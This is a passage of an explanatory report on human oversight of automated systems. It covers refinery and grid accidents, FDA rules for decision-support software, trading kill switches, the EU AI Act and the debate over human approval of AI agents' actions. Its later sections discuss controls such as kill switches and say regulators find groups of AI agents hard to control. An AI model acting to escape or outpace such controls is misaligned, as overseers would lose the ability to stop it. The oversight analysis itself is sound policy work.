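The operators tried to open the valve and eventually vented the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the flare system could not handle the volume, and that a pipe weakened by corrosion broke and released roughly 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre records the time of the accident as 1:23 p.m.

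In roughly the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood in later industry benchmarks. Nobody can read alarms that quickly, let alone work out that one shut valve might be causing many of them.

However, the flood of alarms came late, when the vessels were already overfull. Even if the plant had sounded only ten alarms in those 11 minutes, the operators would still have had to find a blockage that their display concealed. They had a much better chance of preventing the explosion earlier in the day, when the lack of an overview hindered them more than the alarms did. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists both problems, along with poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

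HSE recommended displays that give operators an overview of the whole process, including, where appropriate, a comparison of how much material enters and leaves. Such a display would have shown liquid building up regardless of what the valve indicator showed. HSE also wanted safety-critical alarms to stand out from the rest. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) similarly recommends limiting alarms to a number that operators can monitor and writing down the response to each. It also recommends that the drum that collects liquid before the flare have a high-level alarm that promptly starts emptying it.

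HSE found that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. They did not need to find the fault to shut it down, just as disconnecting Knight's order system did not require finding the fault there. A shutdown would have meant losing some production, while rebuilding the refinery cost about £48 million. A rule requiring a shutdown if levels stayed high for a set time would have removed the need to diagnose the fault under pressure.

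### Alarms that stopped without warning

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The blackout began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on a program that gave visible and audible warnings of events on the grid. The program had stopped working that afternoon, and the operators received no alert that it had failed.

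| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm program stops |
| 2:41 and 2:54 p.m. | The main server and then its backup fail |
| 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41 p.m. | Three high-voltage lines disconnect after touching trees |
| 4:06 p.m. | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the failure begins to spread |
| 4:13 p.m. | The spread is largely over |

The Register (2004) calls the alarm program's breakdown a silent failure. Two parts of the software tried to change the same data at the same moment, which trapped the program in a loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the main server failed. The backup server ran the same software and gave little protection, because it took over the backlog and failed as well.

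One operator had been worried about low voltage as early as 1:13 p.m. and had asked for more support, according to the task force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. But the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* explains that the operators did not know the three lines were out and took no action that might have contained the problem.

An alarm's silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if the alarm is working. The alarm in the earlier rare-event example missed 1% of events. If there is also a 1% chance that it has stopped working without anyone noticing, it will miss about 2%, or twice as many. The operator cannot tell from the control room whether a silent alarm has failed.

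FirstEnergy had two other ways to discover the problem. Its computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. When they restarted the main server at about 3:08 p.m., they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. People at neighbouring utilities and power stations also telephoned with reports that did not match what the operators believed about their grid.

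The operators had an hour to act between the loss of the first line and the loss of Sammis–Star, including the last 25 minutes, after the third line failed. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the wider blackout. But operators would need good evidence before deliberately cutting off so many people, and the missing alarms would have provided much of it.

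NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions allowed the failures to matter. This is useful for assigning responsibility, but a control room also needs a technical safeguard. For example, a separate computer could send the alarm program a test signal every minute and sound a warning if it got no reply. At FirstEnergy, this check would have alerted the operators about 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

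### The Iberian blackout before and after 12:32

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, a panel of 49 experts attributed the blackout to many interacting factors that led to a rapid rise in voltage, which caused generators to disconnect one after another.

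Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and some of its equipment without doing useful work. As Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, large coils called shunt reactors absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control it locally.

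| Time | What happened | Who or what responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two periods of oscillation in power and voltage | Operators reconnected lines, reduced exports and, until 12:24, disconnected reactors |
| 12:22 to 12:28 | Voltage rose, but stayed within limits | Operators connected five reactors |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rose rapidly across Spain | No manual response in time |
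| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal separated from the European grid and collapsed | Automatic protection and load shedding |

In the first half hour, the operators were able to damp the oscillations, and by 12:30 the voltage was falling, according to the Spanish government's investigating committee, the Comité de análisis 28A. But their measures also left the grid less able to absorb the next rise in voltage. Reconnecting lines added reactive power and took load off other lines, and reducing exports lowered the load further.

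The committee's log also shows how long manual control took when the operators were less hurried. The second oscillation ended at 12:22, and voltages then began to climb. The operators connected the first extra reactor at 12:26 and the fifth at 12:28. At 12:32 the voltage started to rise again, and 78 seconds later it was passing the levels that generators had to withstand. If the operators again needed at least four minutes, they needed about three times as long as they had. They might have been faster in an emergency, but they would still have had to notice the rise, choose the reactors and switch them by hand.

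ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and that operators could not connect the rest in time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) says the panel found manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage in that time.

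The automatic protection that did respond made the voltage rise worse. The generators near Granada had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection raised the voltage on the rest of the grid, as did each later disconnection. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, because their owners had set the protection thresholds too low. Each disconnection protected one plant but made conditions worse for the others, much as trading firms did to the market when they stopped their systems in May 2010.

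The grid's emergency plan was no better suited to the problem, because its designers had anticipated a shortage of generation. It disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the already high voltage further. Bialek reports, however, that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

Whether the operators should have done more before 12:32 is disputed. Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, said that controlling voltage earlier could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). Strategic Energy relays a report that blames the grid operator more directly. The report estimates that reconnecting lines added about 2,400 units of reactive power when the system had only 3,300 units of spare capacity to absorb it.

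The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), replied that reactors could not make up for power stations that failed to provide the dynamic control the rules required. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the expert panel also found that some conventional power stations fell short. The panel noted that the operators had followed a procedure agreed with France and had kept the voltage within limits. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the power companies in April 2026, and there were no results when Bialek wrote in August.

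The operators also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Such a display might have revealed the weakness well before 12:32 and given them more time to act. But some remedies would still have been slow. The operators ordered another power station to start at about 12:26, and Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* says this would have taken around an hour and a half.

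Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommended both automatic switching of reactors and better information for operators. Automatic switching addresses the last 78 seconds, and better information could help operators keep more spare capacity before that point. According to Bialek, about half of France's reactors can already connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

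### What hindsight adds and what reports leave out

Readers of an accident report know from the first page which valve was shut or which program had stopped. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. It makes the hot pipe at Three Mile Island look like an obvious clue, because the reader does not have to pick it out from more than 100 alarms and a reassuring light.

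A fairer test would put other crews in a simulator with the same instruments and not tell them the outcome. If most of them also cut back the injection, the plant would need different instruments or training rather than more careful operators. The Davis-Besse incident was an accidental version of this test, but with only one crew.

Albustami and Taha ask whether the Iberian blackout was a rare shock that seems obvious only in hindsight or a visible danger that people neglected. They built a method that checks whether the next event on a grid could set off a chain of overvoltage disconnections. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time protection takes to act. These results need careful interpretation because the researchers designed the method after the accident and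 already knew which mechanism to look for. Grid operators would also need to know how often it would raise a warning on ordinary days.

Knowing how much harm followed a decision can also distort how people judge it. The explosion at Milford Haven injured 26 people, but it happened on a Sunday, when few staff were at work. Some workers had left a building minutes before the blast brought down its concrete ceiling. On a weekday the same decisions in the control room might have led to many deaths, and people would probably have judged the operators more harshly, even though they would have acted in the same way on the same information.

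Accident reports, like the published record of trading failures, leave out most of the occasions on which supervision worked. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident at Three Mile Island, and none of those failures led to severe core damage. Including Three Mile Island, one in ten did. If the ten failures were comparable, that result is consistent with a true risk of anywhere from about 0.25% to 45%.

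Even this small count does not give the operators' success rate. Some of the nine valves may have stuck when the reactor was producing little heat, as at Davis-Besse, and others may have closed without help. To apply the break-even condition for overrides, engineers would also need to know how often operators had cut back emergency injection when the reactor did have enough water.

Investigating events by type rather than outcome would capture more of the cases in which operators intervened successfully. Europe's grid operators did this after 8 January 2021, when a series of disconnections split the continental grid in two. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* describes how automatic and manual measures began immediately, and the two parts were reconnected about an hour later without a general blackout. The Iberian panel has proposed going further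 by adding routine checks after any unexpected generator disconnection in normal operation. If those checks also recorded what operators noticed, what they did and how long it took, they would start to show how often interventions succeed.

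## What the rules require, and the dispute over human approval

Regulators can require changes that accident investigators can only recommend. The rules for medicine, trading and industry all call for somebody to monitor automated decisions or intervene in them, but seldom specify how much time that person must have. US guidance on medical software comes closest, because its criteria include whether a clinician has time to check a recommendation.

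### When urgency makes software a medical device

US law exempts some decision aids for health professionals from regulation as medical devices. Exempt software may not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must use ordinary medical information and support a professional's judgement without directing it. It must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these criteria.

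Under this guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent review test because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to do the review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent, because users cannot adequately consider other information.

The FDA can therefore treat two programs with the same inputs differently. In one example from its guidance, a program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for that program. If it used the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device. The guidance draws similar contrasts elsewhere.

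| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular events | Risk of future events | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Choice of care for chronic pain | Choice of care after an injury or in an emergency |
| Risk of death | 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | During an operation or hospital stay, to guide immediate care |

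An alarm for sepsis or stroke also counts as a device, as does a program that works out a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose.

If software is regulated as a medical device, the manufacturer must usually submit evidence about it to the FDA before selling it. This gives the clinician no extra time, but the FDA's review partly replaces a check that the clinician cannot make.

The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical. A doctor who sees a 24-hour forecast may have an hour to study the reasoning behind it, while a stroke alarm may leave only minutes. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead the prediction reaches. According to Covington, the 2022 guidance already excluded urgent software, but on the grounds that software must support a professional's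 judgement rather than direct it. The result is the same, but the new reason is clearer because it depends on whether the clinician has time to check.

The FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias has weaker support. The agency cites one conference paper from 2004, and later experiments disagree on whether rushed people accept more wrong advice. But the FDA's conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a doctor with no time to check a recommendation has to either rely on it or ignore it.

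Having enough time does not guarantee a proper review either. The guidance recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, methods and validation in plain language, and show when a patient's data are missing. In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, but the program still fails because it does not show which information it used or what most influenced its suggestions.

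These criteria concern what the software is intended to let clinicians do, but clinicians may not do it. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. These tests would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations and measured how many of them users rejected.

### Limits, alerts and kill switches in trading

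Trading rules rely more on limits that people set in advance. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have systems that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

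The EU's Regulation 2017/589 adds duties that apply during trading. A firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to reach somebody who does. Alerts must arrive within five seconds, but the human response only has to be timely. At Citigroup, the desk received its alerts within seconds, and the trader cancelled the basket almost 14 minutes later.

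A firm can have every control that the rules require and still rely on limits that nobody has checked recently. FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, has described firms that let staff raise a limit during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or that failed to restore it afterwards. Citigroup had a similar problem with the price control that it relaxed during the pandemic. The FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls found that compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders, and that some firms' annual self-assessments were incomplete.

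### Industrial AI and the EU's general rule

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies advise plant owners to keep people responsible for safety and to prepare for AI failures. They warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, and that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it.

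People can remain responsible for safety by taking responsibility for an automatic trip's settings and testing. Asking them to approve the trip would only delay it.

The EU's AI Act covers many sectors. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

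Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since many students in the spacecraft experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite knowing that the aid could fail. The article sets no minimum time for intervention, so a maker could provide a working stop button that nobody could press soon enough. Stopping the system may also be unsafe if it is supplying a patient with oxygen.

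These duties do not yet apply. In 2026, EU legislators postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, but not trading programs. Researchers will therefore be unable to study for some time whether the law has changed how people supervise these systems.

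### How much firms and doctors have automated

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth joint survey with the FCA on the subject. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about AI agents.

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
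|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. However, more than twice as many firms use agents that act within predefined rules as use agents that need approval for certain actions. Many firms already rely on preset limits for some tasks. These tasks are probably minor in most cases, since no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive work, such as executing trades or starting payments, within the next year.

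The survey counts firms, so a firm running one small trial counts as much as a firm whose system handles thousands of decisions a day. The firms also reported on themselves, and those that answered the detailed questions may not be typical. While 94% of them had company-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. People do not approve every order, because conventional algorithms have long placed orders too fast for anyone to check. The firms are more cautious about a newer kind of program whose behaviour is harder to predict.

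Doctors also seem to use AI more for paperwork than for urgent decisions. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 US doctors, 66% used AI in their work, but only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Use has probably grown since. The survey did not measure closed-loop devices, which can make hundreds of decisions a day for a single patient.

### The case for approving consequential actions

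Requiring approval has the advantage that the system cannot act if the person is slow to respond. This matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending a large payment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, argues more broadly for human control, on the grounds that the risks to people grow as they cede more control to a system. EU legislators took a similar view of one sensitive use, remote facial recognition. Under Article 14, organisations generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

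Few supporters of human approval want it for every action. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all would take one person more than eight hours. If the triggers select only 50 of those actions, approval would take 25 minutes, and the person could spend longer on each.

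Safety then depends partly on the triggers, which can miss harmful actions. If they select 90% of harmful actions for review and the reviewer stops 60% of those, approval prevents only 54% of harmful actions. The reviewer may stop a smaller share if almost every request is harmless, because approving becomes a habit. Citigroup's trader approved the mistaken basket in less than a minute.

Human approval is also unsuitable when waiting causes harm. A patient whose oxygen is falling needs a response before a nurse is free to approve it, and an operator cannot approve a reactor trip in the second or two available. Supporters can reply that they want to restrict new and risky actions, not emergency safeguards, but someone still has to decide in advance which actions belong in each category.

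### The case for limits and accountability

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that human approval of every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed. In May 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

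In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of AI systems. They thought it was becoming untenable to validate a complex model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs.

The best argument for this position is that limits work at any speed. People can choose them carefully when nothing urgent is happening, and a named manager can answer for the results. At Citigroup, automated limits blocked most of the mistaken basket, while the people who were supposed to monitor the orders stopped none of it.

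But limits protect only against harms somebody anticipated. Spain's emergency plan, for example, was designed for a shortage of generation and made the high voltage worse. Managers may also have to answer for systems they do not understand. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey considered most important. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

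Limits at individual firms also cannot prevent harm from many firms acting together. If 50 firms each let an agent sell $100 million of shares, all 50 agents could respond to the same news and sell $5 billion without any of them exceeding its limit. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank to simulate what makes trading agents behave alike. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at the same danger again that November.

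### A kill switch for the whole market

This danger has led to a debate about a kill switch that would cover more than one firm. Breeden suggested using the simulations to study whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers (2026) described such measures as under consideration and presented the speech as a change after years of officials insisting that existing rules were enough. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had gone further.

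The Bank's assessment of the danger also changed during the year. In April, Breeden wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. Breeden also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both individual AI agents and groups of interacting agents.

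According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of this advisory group of experts from finance, technology and universities worried that using a kill switch on one system could also block payments across the financial system. Members also discussed how AI agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers become harder to use. Some asked whether AI created any risks that ordinary algorithmic trading did not. Others answered that AI systems operate at a different scale and do not always respond the same way to the same situation.

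The harm done by a needless stop is central to this dispute. Suppose only one activation in five prevents a real collapse. The switch is then worth having only if the harm it prevents is more than four times the harm of a needless stop. A short pause in share trading might easily meet that condition, but a stop that prevented people from receiving their wages would be much harder to justify.

A switch that stopped only AI agents could also make a fall in prices worse. In May 2010, many firms' trading programs stopped at the same time, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. If AI agents came to do much of the buying, switching them all off could have the same effect. Pausing all trading would avoid this problem, but exchanges can already do that. A person could not operate either kind of switch in time to prevent a fall like the one that took half a second in 2010. Without an automatic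 trigger, the switch could only limit later damage.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer financial AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, explains that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed. Before launching a product, firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation.

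### The case for varying authority with time and evidence

Bainbridge's advice made authority depend on how quickly a failure develops, while Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes it depend on evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask.

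Green's more serious charge is that such policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. This reassures the public, although the official may rarely catch the errors. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that justification before they may proceed.

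Under the combined position, each action a machine takes would have its own form of supervision. An AI agent might pay routine bills within a cap, ask before making a large payment, and stop trading automatically at a loss limit. Its owner would raise the cap only after a good record and lower it if errors increased. In its guidance on medical software, the FDA already makes part of this distinction by asking manufacturers for more evidence when clinicians have less time.

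Approval by an imperfect reviewer is still better than none if the errors the reviewer catches matter more than the right decisions they reverse. Green's proposal would require the agency to measure both, which few organisations do. Citigroup's managers, for example, did not check whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings.

Another objection is that good evidence takes a long time to collect. Breeden noted that the list of worrying uses of AI could look different within a year, and a firm that tests an agent for a year may have replaced it before the results are ready. Evidence about rare failures takes even longer to collect. The practical answer is to limit what an untested system can do, which sacrifices some of its benefit, and to repeat the tests after a major change. Varying authority also creates more handovers, and at each one a person may misunderstand who is in control.

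### Who takes the blame

A person who supervises a machine may get the blame for errors they could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where the operators became the focus of criticism although a misleading light and poor training had contributed to their mistake.

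Green's argument implies that the problem is worse, because a policy that requires a human decision also exposes the person who makes it to blame. A nurse with a minute to judge an alert may be legally responsible for a treatment whose risks the software maker understood better. If the nurse expects blame for every missed case, they also have a reason to follow the machine, since a mistake that the official system recommended is easier to defend.

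One reply is that somebody must remain answerable, or nobody will have a strong reason to prevent the next failure. That argument supports holding people responsible, but not necessarily the person nearest the machine. The SEC's rule requires the chief executive to certify a broker's controls, and regulators fined Knight and Citigroup for weak firm-level controls. Senior managers can add staff, lower limits or stop using a system, which a trader or technician usually cannot do.

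An operator who had the time, evidence and power to stop an error but did not look is at least partly responsible for it, even if people at the top are responsible too. An investigator can check whether the operator had enough time by comparing the time available with the time other trained people need for the same task. If most of them would also have been too late, blaming the operator will not prevent the error from happening again.

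A bank's managers may be unable to inspect a supplier's system, but they can set limits on it, refuse to buy it, or make the contract depend on test results and notice of changes. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that suppliers often change their systems at short notice, so a manager may be responsible for software that differs from the version the bank tested.
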